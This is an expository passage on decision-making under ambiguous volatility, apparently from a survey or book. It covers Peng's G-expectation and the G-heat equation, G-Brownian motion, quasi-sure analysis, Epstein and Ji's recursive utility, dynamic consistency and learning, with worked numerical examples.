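Avellaneda, Levy and Paras (1994) first worked out their model in an unpublished manuscript on a trinomial tree, where the price can go up, go down or take a middle value at each step. Epstein and Ji describe such a tree with urns, one per period, each holding 100 balls. Drawing a red ball moves the path up by √h, a green ball moves it down by √h, and a yellow ball leaves it where it is. The decision maker knows that each urn has as many red balls as green ones and at most 20 yellow ones. The probability p of moving can therefore be anything from 0.8 to 1, and it may differ from urn to urn.

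The average step is zero whatever the urn contains, so there is no ambiguity about the drift. The variance of a step is ph, so the variance per year lies between 0.8 and 1.

A bet pays 1 if the path is back at its start after two steps. We find its lowest expected value by working backwards.

- If the path moved at the first step, it returns with probability p/2, which is lowest at p = 0.8. The bet is then worth 0.4.
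- If the path did not move, it must stay still again, which has probability 1 − p. This is lowest at p = 1, and the bet is then worth 0.
- At the start, the bet is worth 0.4 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8. The value is 0.32.

If both urns had to have the same p, the probability of being back at the start would be p²/2 + (1 − p)². For p between 0.8 and 1, this is lowest at p = 0.8, where it is 0.36. The probability can fall below 0.36 if the second urn's p can depend on the first draw.

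A decision maker who allowed only a constant p would therefore be dynamically inconsistent. As with unknown drift, the set of priors must be rectangular.

The calculation at each node now involves three possible values for tomorrow, Y_up, Y_same and Y_down. Today's expected value is

Y_same + p × [(Y_up + Y_down)/2 − Y_same].

With unknown drift, the effect of ambiguity was proportional to the gap between Y_up and Y_down. Here it is proportional to the difference between their average and Y_same, which is a discrete second derivative. If the three values lie on a straight line, p has no effect.

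As h shrinks, values on the tree approach those of a continuous-time model whose volatility can take any value between the square root of 0.8 and 1. Epstein and Ji take this from a generalisation of Donsker's theorem, the classical result that random walks converge to Brownian motion.

Epstein and Ji also answer the objection that a sophisticated investor should not be uncertain about volatility, since frequent observation of the price reveals it. They argue, much as Chen and Epstein did for drift, that she may find the past an unreliable guide to next year because the market can change for reasons she doesn't understand. In practice the bounds might well depend on what she has seen, but there is no guarantee that they will ever converge.

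### The G-heat equation

The Black–Scholes–Barenblatt equation is enough to value an option whose payoff depends only on the final share price. Payoffs that depend on the whole price path are much harder to value and require a more general method. Peng (2006), in *G-Expectation, G-Brownian Motion and Related Stochastic Calculus of Itô Type*, built such a method from an equation with only one more parameter than the classical heat equation.

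The heat equation describes how warmth spreads along a rod, and since Louis Bachelier and Albert Einstein in the early 1900s mathematicians have also used it to describe Brownian motion. Suppose that a quantity starts at x and changes over a period t by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and variance σ²t. Let u(t, x) be the expected value of a payoff φ that depends on where it ends. Then u satisfies

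∂u/∂t = ½σ² ∂²u/∂x², with u(0, x) = φ(x).

Here t is the time that remains, so the payoff itself is the starting condition. Peng replaces the right-hand side by G(∂²u/∂x²), where

G(a) = ½σ_max² a if a ≥ 0, and G(a) = ½σ_min² a if a < 0.

This is the same as taking the largest value of ½σ²a over all permitted volatilities. The result is the G-heat equation,

∂u/∂t = G(∂²u/∂x²), with u(0, x) = φ(x).

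The equation has exactly one solution for every bounded payoff φ that is Lipschitz (its slope is bounded). The solution is smooth if σ_min is above zero, but may have kinks if σ_min is zero, so the equation must then be understood in a weaker sense, that of viscosity solutions.

A random variable X is G-normal if Ê[φ(X)] = u(1, 0) for every such φ. No single curve gives the values of all payoffs, as the bell curve does for an ordinary normal variable, so the distribution can be described only by listing those values. The value of a convex φ is its ordinary expected value with volatility σ_max, and that of a concave φ is its ordinary expected value with σ_min. With bounds of 15 and 25, for instance, Ê[X²] = 625 and Ê[−X²] = −225, so the variance can be anything from 225 to 625. There is no ambiguity about the mean, which is 0.

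A bet that pays 1 if X is at least 0 is neither convex nor concave. (It is not Lipschitz either, because it jumps, but one can approximate it by steep continuous payoffs.) Under every constant volatility its expected value is 1/2. To solve the G-heat equation, guess that u curves upwards for x below 0 and downwards for x above 0, and let a be its value at 0. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the pieces are

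u(t, x) = 2a Φ(x/(σ_max√t)) for x ≤ 0,

u(t, x) = 1 − 2(1 − a) Φ(−x/(σ_min√t)) for x ≥ 0.

Each piece solves the ordinary heat equation with its own volatility, and they meet at a. Their slopes at 0 must also match, which requires a/σ_max = (1 − a)/σ_min, or

a = σ_max/(σ_max + σ_min).

With volatility bounds of 15 and 25, the highest expected value is 25/40 = 0.625 and, by symmetry, the lowest is 0.375. The highest value exceeds 0.5 because volatility is 25 whenever the path is below its start, which gives it a good chance of climbing back, and 15 whenever it is above, which helps to keep it there.

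The G-normal distribution can also produce skewness without drift. Peng notes that X³ and −X³ have the same G-expectation, which is zero in the classical case and positive when volatility is ambiguous. If volatility is high after gains and low after losses, large gains become more likely than large losses of the same size. The opposite pattern makes large losses more likely.

The G-normal distribution shares a property with the ordinary normal distribution. If X has this distribution, and Y has the same distribution and is independent from X, then aX + bY has the same distribution as √(a² + b²)X. In his 2007 notes, Peng defines the G-normal distribution by this property and shows that the distribution is also the limit in a version of the central limit theorem.

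### From one date to a whole path

So far the payoff depends on a single number. Peng next takes a path B that starts at 0 and a payoff that depends on its changes over finitely many periods, say from 0 to t₁, from t₁ to t₂ and so on. He values it backwards:

1. Treat all the changes except the last as known numbers. The payoff is then a function of the last change alone, and the G-heat equation gives its value. This value is a function of the earlier changes.
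2. Treat all of those except the latest as known, and value the result with the G-heat equation again.
3. Continue until no changes are left. The number that remains is the G-expectation of the payoff.

An example is a payoff equal to the square of the change in B over the second half of the year minus the square of its change over the first half. If volatility is between 15 and 25 a year, the highest expected square over half a year is 625/2 = 312.5 and the lowest is 225/2 = 112.5. Once the first change x is known, the payoff's highest expected value is 312.5 − x². At the start, it is 312.5 − 112.5 = 200, and this worst case occurs when volatility is 15 in the first half and 25 in the second. Under any constant volatility, the payoff's expected value would be 0 because both halves have the same expected square.

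The conditional G-expectation at t₁, written Ê[X | F₁], is the result of stopping this procedure when only the change up to t₁ is left. In the example it is 312.5 − x². Continuing from there gives the G-expectation today, so the tower property, Ê[Ê[X | F₁]] = Ê[X], is built into the definition. The dates at which one stops do not affect the answer, because solving the G-heat equation over a period s and then over a period t gives the same result as solving it once over s + t.

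The conditional values are monotone and translation invariant, but multiplying by a known number is less simple than for an ordinary expectation. If η is known at t, then

Ê[ηX | F_t] = ηÊ[X | F_t] when η is positive, and |η|Ê[−X | F_t] when it is negative,

because a negative multiple turns the worst case for X into the best one.

Some payoffs, such as the average of B over the year, depend on the path at every moment. To include them, Peng completes the space of payoffs that depend on finitely many dates. He measures the distance between two payoffs X and Y by Ê[|X − Y|], the highest expected size of their difference, and adds every limit under this distance. The average over the year is the limit of averages of 12 monthly values, 365 daily values and so on. Since |Ê[X] − Ê[Y]| is at most this distance, the values converge when the payoffs do. The conditional values converge too, so the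 tower property still holds.

Unlike g-expectation, the procedure needs no given probability measure. Peng compares this to the intrinsic geometry of a surface, which one can study without referring to the surrounding space.

### Independence has a direction

In the backward procedure, the later changes in B have the same range of possible distributions whatever the earlier ones were. This is the meaning of independence in the theory. *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty* (2010), a set of lecture notes by Peng, defines Y as independent from X if, for every suitable function φ,

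Ê[φ(X, Y)] = Ê[ψ(X)], where ψ(x) = Ê[φ(x, Y)].

One first takes the expectation of φ with X fixed at x, then takes the expectation of the result as a function of X. For an ordinary expectation this is the usual definition of independence, and if Y is independent from X, then X is independent from Y. This symmetry need not hold for a sublinear expectation, because the result can depend on which variable is fixed first.

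*G-Lévy Processes under Sublinear Expectations* (2009) illustrates this with the payoff XY², where X and Y have the same distribution, with an unambiguous mean and an ambiguous variance. Two of the urns that Epstein and Ji describe can serve as a numerical example. Each draw counts as 1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for yellow, so its expected square is between 0.8 and 1.

Suppose X comes first and Y is independent from it. If X is 1, the payoff is Y², and its highest expected value is 1. If X is −1, the payoff is −Y², and its highest expected value is −0.8. X is equally likely to be 1 or −1, with a probability of at most 1/2 each, so

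Ê[XY²] = ½ × 1 − ½ × 0.8 = 0.1.

Now suppose Y comes first and X is independent from it. Once Y is known, the payoff is a fixed multiple of X, whose expected value is 0 under every prior. The value today is therefore 0.

The two answers differ because the probabilities for the later draw may depend on the earlier result. In the first case, the worst prior has no yellow balls in the second urn after red and 20 after green. In the second case, the later draw has mean zero for every composition of the urn, so the earlier result cannot change its mean. The word "independent" is somewhat misleading here, because it means that the decision maker's range of possible distributions for the later draw stays the same whatever the earlier result. Under a particular prior in her set, the two draws may still be strongly related.

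*The Independence under Sublinear Expectations* (2011) proves that independence in both directions is almost impossible. If the distribution of X is ambiguous, Y is not constant, and each is independent from the other, then both must be maximally distributed. A variable is maximally distributed if the decision maker knows only the set of values it can take, so the value of any payoff φ(X) is the largest φ(x) over that set.

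For a path, the natural direction is the order of the changes in time. Quantities such as the returns on two shares in the same month have no such order, so a modeller who wants them to be independent has to choose which comes first, and the choice can affect the values.

### The priors behind G-expectation

Every sublinear expectation is the highest expected value over some set of priors, so G-expectation must have one too. Laurent Denis and Claude Martini had independently studied uncertain volatility by starting from the priors. Peng learned of their work when he met Denis at a workshop in Evry in July 2006, and the two approaches turned out to be closely linked. Denis, Hu and Peng (2008), in *Function spaces and capacity related to a Sublinear Expectation*, identified the set. (A journal published the paper in 2011.)

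Take an ordinary Brownian motion W and let θ be any process that depends only on the past of W and stays between σ_min and σ_max. Add up the movements of W after multiplying each by the current value of θ. The result, B^θ_t = ∫_0^t θ_s dW_s, is a path with volatility θ and no drift, and its probability distribution is a prior P_θ. For every payoff that depends on finitely many dates,

Ê[X] = sup { E_θ[X] : σ_min ≤ θ_s ≤ σ_max at all times }.

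The proof for a payoff φ at a single date T runs as follows:

1. Let v(t, x) be the highest expected payoff over all permitted volatility processes when the path is at x at time t.
2. Given any two volatility processes from t on, a third can follow whichever does better after the history up to t. So finding the highest value at t and then the highest expected value of that result at an earlier date gives the same answer as a single search.
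3. Apply this to a very short period. The expected change in v consists of the passing of time and half the squared volatility times the second derivative. Under the best choice of volatility these must add up to zero, which is the G-heat equation run backwards from T.
4. The equation has only one solution, so v agrees with the u in Peng's definition.

Repeating the argument at each date extends it to payoffs that depend on several dates. Step 2 is the pasting that Epstein and Schneider require of a rectangular set, applied to volatilities.

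Denis and colleagues then add to the set every limit of such priors. Under all of them, the expected fourth power of a change in B over a period of length h is at most a constant times h². This bound rules out arbitrarily jagged paths and makes the enlarged set weakly compact, so for every bounded, continuous payoff, some prior in the set attains the highest expected value.

Priors with different constant volatilities put all their weight on disjoint sets of paths. There are uncountably many constant volatilities between 15 and 25, but a single probability measure can give positive weight to only countably many disjoint sets. So no single measure can serve as a reference for all these priors, and no g-expectation is at least as high as the expectation under every prior for every payoff.

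The theory therefore replaces "with probability one" with "quasi-surely", which means with probability one under every prior in the set. With bounds of 15 and 25, realised volatility over the year is quasi-surely between 15 and 25. It differs from 20 with probability one under nearly all the priors with a constant volatility, but not quasi-surely, because one of them has a volatility of exactly 20. Updating beliefs after an event that some of the priors rule out is a separate difficulty, which Epstein and Ji faced when they turned the theory into a model of utility.

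The completion also leaves out some simple bets. Soner, Touzi and Zhang (2010), in *Martingale Representation Theorem for the G-expectation*, construct a bounded payoff that is not in Peng's space. A bet that pays 1 if realised volatility is exactly 20 is also excluded. Any continuous payoff that is close to 1 at 20 is also close to 1 at 20.001, where the bet pays nothing, and some prior assigns probability 1 to a volatility of 20.001. The highest expected difference between the bet and a continuous approximation therefore never shrinks to zero. One can still define the bet's highest expected value directly from the priors, but Peng's construction does not supply its conditional values.

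Fixed bounds are another limitation, since a trader would usually want to widen them after a crash and narrow them in calm markets. Nutz (2013), in *Random G-Expectations*, lets the bounds depend on the path so far. This interferes with pasting, because a volatility that stays within the bounds along one path may leave them along a nearby path. Nutz therefore assumes that the bounds vary continuously with the path and pastes only priors whose volatility stays a small distance inside the bounds. The resulting conditional values again have the tower property.

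### Brownian motion without a known clock

Peng calls the path B a G-Brownian motion under G-expectation. Its changes over periods of equal length have the same G-normal distribution, and each change is independent from the path before it. It differs from ordinary Brownian motion in its quadratic variation ⟨B⟩_t, the limit of the sum of squared changes up to time t as the intervals between observations shrink.

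For an ordinary Brownian motion with a volatility of 20, the quadratic variation ⟨B⟩_t is 400t, so it grows at a known rate. For a G-Brownian motion with volatility bounds of 15 and 25, the rate can be anything from 225 to 625 at each moment. The decision maker can observe ⟨B⟩_1 after a year, but beforehand she knows only that it will be between 225 and 625. It is maximally distributed, so a contract that pays the distance between ⟨B⟩_1 and 400 has a highest expected value of 225, reached when the volatility is 25 all year. Peng notes that all the ambiguity about B is in its quadratic variation.

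Changes in ⟨B⟩ are independent of the past and have the same distribution over periods of equal length. In ordinary probability, a continuous process with these properties and no Brownian part must change at a constant rate.

Gains from betting on B are easier to handle. Suppose that she holds η_s units of B at each date s, where η_s depends only on the path up to s. Her total gain is the stochastic integral ∫η dB. Since B has no drift under any prior, the expected gain is 0 under all of them, and adding such a gain to another payoff does not change that payoff's value. The expected square of the gain does depend on volatility:

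Ê[(∫_0^T η_s dB_s)²] = Ê[∫_0^T η_s² d⟨B⟩_s].

Itô's formula, the basic rule of calculus for Brownian motion, describes how a smooth function Φ of the path changes. Peng proves that for a G-Brownian motion it reads

Φ(B_t) = Φ(B_0) + ∫_0^t Φ′(B_s) dB_s + ½ ∫_0^t Φ″(B_s) d⟨B⟩_s.

In the classical formula for a path with known volatility σ, the last integral has σ² ds in place of d⟨B⟩_s, so one can compute it from the path and the elapsed time. Here the integral also depends on how volatility develops. For Φ(x) = x², the formula gives B_t² = 2∫B dB + ⟨B⟩_t, so the square of B equals the gains from a betting strategy plus an amount that grows at an unknown rate.

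### G-martingales and the part that only falls

A martingale is a process whose expected future value always equals its present value, like a player's wealth in a fair game. A G-martingale is a process M with Ê[M_t | F_s] = M_s for all s < t. By the tower property, the value of any payoff over time is a G-martingale.

Take the payoff B_1² with bounds of 15 and 25. Its value at time t is

M_t = B_t² + 625(1 − t),

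because the highest expected variance for the remaining time is 625 a year. Substituting Itô's formula for B_t² gives

M_t = 625 + 2∫_0^t B_s dB_s − (625t − ⟨B⟩_t).

The bracket can't fall, since ⟨B⟩ grows by at most 625 a year. If volatility is 25 throughout, the bracket stays at 0 and M behaves like an ordinary martingale. If volatility is 20 throughout, the bracket reaches 625 − 400 = 225 by the end of the year. M then drifts downwards by this amount, because the variance each day is lower than in the worst case.

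Soner and colleagues proved that such a part appears in general. For almost every payoff X whose square has a finite value, there are a betting strategy H and a process K that starts at 0 and never falls, such that

Ê[X | F_t] = Ê[X] + ∫_0^t H_s dB_s − K_t

holds quasi-surely, and −K is itself a G-martingale. So K never falls along any path, yet looking ahead from any date, the lowest expected increase in K is always zero, since volatility might follow the worst case from then on. Their result also covers a lower bound of zero. The classical representation theorem behind g-expectation has no K.

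For payoffs that depend on finitely many dates, with σ_min above zero, *Some Estimates for Martingale Representation under G-Expectation* (2010) gives K explicitly. There is a process η such that

K_t = ∫_0^t 2G(η_s) ds − ∫_0^t η_s d⟨B⟩_s.

When the payoff depends only on B's final position, η is half the second derivative of the value with respect to B's current position. In the example η is 1, and the formula gives 625t − ⟨B⟩_t as before. K grows when volatility is below its upper bound if the value curves upwards, or above its lower bound if the value curves downwards.

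The negative of a G-martingale is usually not a G-martingale. When volatility is 15, −M in the example rises on average, so its highest expected future value is above its present value. If both M and −M are G-martingales, M is called symmetric, and K is zero. B and the gains from betting on it are symmetric. Vorbrink (2010), in *Financial Markets with Volatility Uncertainty*, explains the difference in terms of the priors. A symmetric G-martingale is an ordinary martingale under every prior. Any other G-martingale is a martingale under the worst prior for the payoff, and its expected future value under every other prior is at most its present value.

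The expected value of the final K under a prior P is Ê[X] − E_P[X], which is how much less the payoff is worth under P than in the worst case. This is because betting gains have an expected value of zero under every prior, and the payoff's value at the end is the payoff itself. In the uncertain volatility model, a dealer who sells the one-year call for 9.95 and trades in the share according to H can pay the buyer whatever happens, and she keeps K. If volatility is 20 percent throughout the year, the call was worth 7.97, so she keeps 1.98 on average.

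## Utility when drift and volatility are both unknown, 2010 to 2014 and after

G-expectation gives the value of a payoff when the volatility is unknown but the drift is known. A theory of choice based on it must also allow for unknown drift and specify how the decision maker will value her plans in every situation she might reach. Specifying those values is harder than it was for Chen and Epstein, because when volatility is unknown she can reach situations that are impossible under some of her priors.

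### Updating on an event of probability zero

Suppose a decision maker considers two priors for a path B, one with a volatility of 15 throughout the year and one with a volatility of 25. After half a year, the squared changes in B add up to 112.5 with probability one under the first prior and 312.5 under the second, so no path is possible under both priors.

If the squared changes have added up to 312.5, applying Bayes' rule to the first prior would require her to divide by the probability it gave to this event, which is zero. In continuous time, a conditional expectation is a function of the path so far, and its definition allows it to take any values on a set of paths that has probability zero. On a path that has had a volatility of 25, the first prior's expected value for the rest of the year could therefore be 0 or a million. So she can't simply take the highest conditional expectation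 over her priors, path by path. Chen and Epstein avoided this problem because their priors all give probability zero to the same sets of paths.

The decision maker also cannot ignore an event just because one prior rules it out. Epstein and Ji (2011), in *Ambiguous Volatility, Possibility and Utility in Continuous Time*, point out that a cautious person would refuse a bet that would lose her enough money if the event happened. The event matters to her today, so her plan has to cover it.

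### Working with all the priors at once

Denis and Martini (2006), in *A theoretical framework for the pricing of contingent claims*, asked how much money a seller needs to be sure of meeting an obligation by trading when she knows only bounds on volatility. They replaced the reference probability with a capacity, which assigns each set of paths the square root of its highest probability under any prior. A statement holds quasi-surely if it fails only on a set of capacity zero, and two payoffs that differ only on such a set are treated as equal. This approach became known as quasi-sure analysis.

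The seller's trading gains need a definition that works under every prior. If she changes her holdings on only finitely many dates, her gain is a finite sum of holdings times price changes, which she can compute on each path without using probabilities. Denis and Martini bound the highest expected square of such a gain across the priors. The bound implies that similar strategies have similar gains under every prior, so the gain from a more complicated strategy can be defined as a limit of these sums. They then obtain the quadratic variation as B_t² − 2∫B dB. This is the same random variable under every prior, so the seller can measure realised volatility without knowing which prior is right.

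The method covers only quasi-continuous payoffs, those continuous outside an open set of paths with arbitrarily small capacity. The volatility of B at a given moment is not quasi-continuous.

### A value on every path

Nutz avoided the problem of probability-zero events by a different definition. Fix the path ω up to date t, and treat the payoff as a function X^{t,ω} of what happens next. The conditional value is

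Ê_t[X](ω) = sup { E_P[X^{t,ω}] : P in P(t, ω) },

where P(t, ω) contains the priors for the rest of the path that respect the volatility bounds after ω. This is the supremum of a set of ordinary numbers, so it exists on every path, however unlikely. It also agrees with Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Under any prior P, it equals with probability one the highest conditional expectation among the priors that agree with P up to t.

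The proof of the tower property has to paste together a good continuation for each history. There are too many histories to treat one by one, so Nutz sorts them into countably many groups of similar paths and uses one continuation for each group. This step requires the assumption that the volatility bounds vary continuously with the path.

The assumption excludes some natural rules, such as a trader raising her upper bound on volatility to 35 whenever last month's realised volatility was above 20. Two paths can stay arbitrarily close together while one is much more jagged than the other, so realised volatility does not vary continuously with the path.

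Nutz and van Handel (2012), in *Constructing Sublinear Expectations on Path Space*, removed the restriction. They start with any family of sets P(t, ω) and impose three conditions:

- The set of all pairs of a history and a prior permitted after it is analytic, meaning that it is the image of a Borel set under a Borel function. One can then choose a continuation for each history by a rule regular enough to average over.
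- If a prior is permitted at one date, its conditional version is permitted at any later date, after almost every history under that prior.
- If one follows a permitted prior up to a later date and then switches to permitted continuations, chosen by such a rule, the result is permitted.

Under these conditions the tower property holds on every path, and it also holds for random dates, such as the first day on which the price falls below 50. The second condition implies that a prior's conditional expectation is never above the later value, so the direct value today is at most the backward one. For the reverse inequality, after each history one can choose a continuation whose expected value is within a small ε of the highest. The third condition allows these continuations to be pasted into a prior whose expected value is within ε of the backward value.

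The last two conditions are rectangularity in continuous time. The first has no counterpart on a finite tree, where any choice of continuations is allowed. In *Conditional nonlinear expectations*, Bartl (2016) showed in a general setting that the tower property is equivalent to a pasting property of the sets of priors.

The new construction gives conditional values to many payoffs that Peng's does not, such as a bet that pays 1 if realised volatility over the year is exactly 20. The bet wins if the squared changes over the year add up to 400. With volatility between 15 and 25, the second half of the year can contribute anything from 112.5 to 312.5. At mid-year, the bet's highest expected value is therefore 1 if the total so far is at most 287.5, and 0 otherwise.

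Someone who values bets on whether the variance rate takes an exact value has to specify her priors more exactly than someone who values only bounded continuous payoffs. Nutz and van Handel compare a person who thinks that the variance per year is always either 1 or 2 with one who thinks that it can be anything from 1 to 2. The two people agree on the value of every bounded continuous payoff, because rapid switching between 1 and 2 looks almost the same as a steady 1.5. But they disagree about the event "the variance rate is always 1.5", whose highest probability is 0 for the first person and 1 for the second.

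Nutz and van Handel also showed that the usual axioms of set theory do not guarantee that one can take the highest conditional value of a payoff at one date, change its sign, and then find the highest conditional value of the result at an earlier date. Their counterexample is contrived, and it does not affect someone who uses only the highest value or only the lowest.

### Epstein and Ji's utility

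These priors differ only in volatility. Epstein and Ji also wanted to include the drift, so they built their priors from the decision maker's hypotheses about the next instant.

1. For each date t and history ω, there is a set Θ_t(ω) of pairs (μ, σ), the combinations of drift and volatility that she thinks possible for the next instant.
2. A hypothesis is a rule that picks one of these pairs for every date and every history.
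3. Put the rule into the equation dX_t = μ_t dt + σ_t dB_t, where B is an ordinary Brownian motion and the pair (μ_t, σ_t) depends on the path of X so far. The distribution of X is a prior. Every hypothesis for which the equation has a unique solution contributes one.
4. To update the prior at date t after the history ω, restart the equation there. X follows ω up to t, and the rule determines the rest.
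5. The conditional value Ê[X | F_t] of a payoff X is its highest expected value over all the updated priors.

Step 4 works after every history because the rule covers even those that have probability zero under its own prior. Under the hypothesis "the volatility is always 15", for example, volatility will be 15 in the second half of the year even if it was 25 in the first. Epstein and Ji prove that the updated prior is the one given by Bayes' rule wherever Bayes' rule applies. They compare this treatment of zero-probability histories to game theory, where a player's beliefs have to cover moves that she is sure her opponent will not make.

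The sets in step 1 can take many forms. In the simplest, the drift and the volatility each have their own interval and can combine in any way. They can also move together, with μ = μ_min + z and σ² = σ²_min + 2z/γ for z between 0 and some upper limit. If μ_min is 1 percent, σ_min is 15 percent, γ = 2 and z goes up to 4 percent, the possibilities range from a drift of 1 percent with a volatility of 15 percent to a drift of 5 percent with a volatility of 25 percent. If she has two expert models of volatility that fit the data equally well, she can allow any value between their two forecasts at each moment, because she cannot be sure that either model is right.

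Epstein and Ji assume that the sets are convex and bounded, that volatility stays above some positive level, and that the sets vary continuously with the history. By their conditioning theorem, the conditional values then extend uniquely from continuous payoffs to a much larger space, where they are monotone and sub-additive and have the tower property. Nutz had required the set of possible volatilities to have an interior. Applied to pairs of drift and volatility, this requirement would exclude a known drift or a known volatility, because a line segment has no interior in the plane. Epstein and Ji weaken it, so their model includes both Chen and Epstein's drifts and Peng's G-Brownian motion as special cases.

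The utility of a consumption plan c at date t is

V_t = −Ê[−∫_t^T f(c_s, V_s) ds | F_t],

with the same kind of aggregator f as in Chen and Epstein's model. If f is Lipschitz in V, the equation has exactly one solution, and for any later date τ

V_t = −Ê[−∫_t^τ f(c_s, V_s) ds − V_τ | F_t].

So she can work backwards from her utility at τ, as in the earlier models.

### Which volatility is the worst?

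Epstein and Ji fully solve the case in which the logarithm of consumption has no drift and an ambiguous volatility, and utility is u(c) = c^α/α, so the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1 − α. The worst case is the highest volatility at all times if α is negative and the lowest if α is positive. The same volatility remains the worst at every later node.

Suppose consumption starts at 100 and the volatility of its logarithm is between 15 and 25 percent. The table gives the sure amounts that are as good as the uncertain consumption one year from now.

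| | Volatility 15% | Volatility 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Average consumption | 101.1 | 103.2 |
| Sure equivalent, α = −2 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| Sure equivalent, α = 1/2 | 100.6 | 101.6 |

For someone with α = 1/2, who is averse to risk and ambiguity, low volatility is the worst case. Higher volatility in log consumption raises average consumption, and at this level of risk aversion the higher average outweighs the extra risk. If average consumption were the same at every volatility, high volatility would be the worst case for any risk-averse person.

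When drift and volatility move together, the worst case again depends on a person's risk aversion. Her sure equivalent grows at the rate μ + ασ²/2. In the example with γ = 2, a person with α = −1 has a growth rate of −0.1 percent when drift and volatility are both at their lowest and 1.9 percent when both are at their highest, so she fears the low drift. For a person with α = −4, the rates are −3.5 and −7.5 percent, so she fears the high volatility. If drift and volatility could vary independently, each within its own interval, both people would fear low drift combined with high volatility, which this model excludes.

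### Weak dynamic consistency

Epstein and Schneider's definition of dynamic consistency has a weak part and a strict part. The weak part requires a decision maker to rank one plan at least as high as another now if she is certain to do so later. The strict part requires her to strictly prefer that plan now if she will also sometimes strictly prefer it later. When volatility is ambiguous, the weak part still holds, but the strict part can fail.

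Epstein and Ji show this with two plans. Let e be the consumption stream from the last example, with α negative and volatility between 15 and 25 percent. Plan c is the same as e until mid-year, then adds a bonus that depends on realised volatility in the first half. The bonus is one unit of consumption if that volatility was 15 percent. It shrinks to zero as volatility rises to 20.6 percent, where the variance is halfway between its bounds, and stays zero above that.

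At the start, c is at least as good as e, because it never pays less. But the worst prior for e has a volatility of 25 percent throughout, and under that prior the bonus is zero with probability one. The lowest expected utility of c is therefore no higher than that of e, so she is indifferent between them. At mid-year she will rank c at least as high as e whatever has happened, and she will strictly prefer c if realised volatility was 15 percent, because c then pays one unit more for the rest of the year. This event has probability zero under her worst prior, although it is certain under the prior with a constant volatility of 15 percent.

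So she might pick e at the start, because she is indifferent between e and c, and regret it at mid-year. She would also give up the bonus without compensation. This can't happen in Chen and Epstein's model with bounded drifts, because its priors are equivalent and such a bonus has some value even under the worst one.

The strict part of the definition depends on which events she regards as impossible, and this is not obvious when her priors disagree. One could apply it only to events that have positive probability under every prior. The strict requirement would then hold whenever some prior attains the lowest value, but it would not cover the event in the example or any other event that only some volatilities allow.

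The part of the definition that still holds rules out most reversals. Suppose one plan is strictly the best at the start, but in some situations at mid-year she would rather switch to another. If a plan that follows the first and makes exactly those switches is available, she will rank it at least as high as the first in every situation at mid-year, so she must also rank it at least as high at the start. This contradicts the first plan being strictly the best, so she would abandon the plan she chose only if it had tied with another at the start.

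She can break a tie by choosing, among the plans that are equally good today, one that will still be optimal at every later date quasi-surely. Epstein and Ji use this rule and predict that she picks c. They expected such a plan to exist under suitable conditions but did not prove it in general.

### Can she not just measure the volatility?

The objection that an investor can measure volatility has some merit. If volatility is constant at 20, an estimate from n observations has a standard error of about 20/√(2n). This is 3.1 for a month of daily observations and 0.35 for a month of five-minute observations, of which there are about 1,640. A critic might conclude that priors that differ on which events are possible are easy to tell apart, so a theory of lasting ambiguity needs only equivalent priors.

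Epstein and Ji reply, as before, that the past need not constrain the future. Under the priors with constant volatilities of 15 and 25, past and future volatility are the same, so a short stretch of data is enough to choose between them. But the decision maker's set also contains priors under which volatility is 20 until today and anything between 15 and 25 tomorrow. The data can therefore rule out many accounts of past volatility without narrowing the range for the next instant.

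Even measurements of volatility may be less certain than the objection requires. Epstein and Ji quote Peter Carr and Roger Lee, who stress in their survey of volatility derivatives that short-term volatility is "not directly observable". Traders infer it from option prices, and noise in those prices makes it hard to identify a single model of how volatility behaves.

The reply justifies using an interval, but not keeping it the same regardless of the data. Volatility tends to persist, so after a month at 15 percent most investors would expect the next day's volatility to be closer to 15 than to 25. The model allows the set of pairs to depend on history in any way that meets the technical conditions, but it gives no rule for how the set should change.

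Epstein and Ji also discuss a less radical model, in which the decision maker knows today's volatility and only the drift of volatility is ambiguous. The priors in this model are equivalent, so Chen and Epstein's theory applies and she is dynamically consistent in the strict sense. However, she must be sure of the volatility of volatility. Epstein and Ji suspect that in many cases the evidence about this quantity is no better than the evidence about volatility itself, and that the conclusions are just as sensitive to it. The simpler model has a clear advantage for someone who is content to treat the volatility of volatility as known.

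### Learning with a consistent set of priors

Epstein and Ji later worked out how a cautious and consistent person learns about a fixed unknown drift in *Optimal Learning and Ellsberg's Urns* (2017) and *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2022). She can bet on a colour from an urn with known even odds or from an ambiguous urn, and she may postpone the choice. While she waits, she pays a cost c per unit of time and watches a signal Z. The signal has a known volatility σ, and its drift is the ambiguous urn's bias, which is either α or −α. A bet on the colour that the bias favours is worth α more than a bet on the known urn, and a bet on the other colour is worth α less. Her set of priors includes every probability between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2 that the bias is α.

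Let α = 0.2, σ = 1 and ε = 0.2. The probability of a positive bias is then between 0.4 and 0.6, and the signal's expected drift is between −0.04 and 0.04. When Z reaches 5, updating by Bayes' rule raises the probability to between 0.83 and 0.92 and the expected drift to between 0.13 and 0.17. Unlike Chen and Epstein's fixed interval, the drift interval here narrows as evidence accumulates.

Epstein and Ji solve her problem exactly. Define

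l(r) = 2 log(r/(1 − r)) + 1/(1 − r) − 1/r,

and let r̂ be the number above 1/2 for which l(r̂) = 2α³/(cσ²). If (1 + ε)/2 is above r̂, she refuses to learn and bets on the known urn at once. Otherwise she watches until she is confident enough to bet on the ambiguous urn.

With a cost of 0.01, r̂ is just under 0.6, so she refuses to learn. If the cost is halved, r̂ rises to 0.68 and she learns. She then watches until Z reaches 3.7 in either direction, while a person with the single prior 1/2 would stop at 3.4. Ambiguity can therefore prevent learning or prolong it. She never refuses free information in this model, since r̂ approaches 1 as the cost falls to zero.

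Her refusal at a cost of 0.01 is hard to defend. She could watch until Z reaches 1.9 in either direction and then bet on the colour it favours. After costs, this plan is worth 0.038 more on average than an immediate bet on the known urn. By symmetry, the gain is the same whether the bias is α or −α, so she turns down a gain that is the same under all the priors she started with.

She does so because her set of priors has to be rectangular, and so includes a pasted prior under which a positive bias has a low probability whenever the signal is positive and a high one whenever it is negative. Under this prior the signal tends to drift back towards zero at first, so learning takes longer and costs more. But she knows that the bias is fixed. As with the three-colour urn, the rectangular set leaves out something she knows about the whole path, and dynamic consistency leads her to a choice that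 none of her original priors supports.

*Optimal Learning Under Robustness and Time-Consistency* also solves a robust version of the classical statistical problem of testing two hypotheses about the unknown drift of a Brownian signal. The volatility of the signal is known in both applications, so they do not show how to update the range of possible volatilities in light of data.

### Epstein–Zin utility

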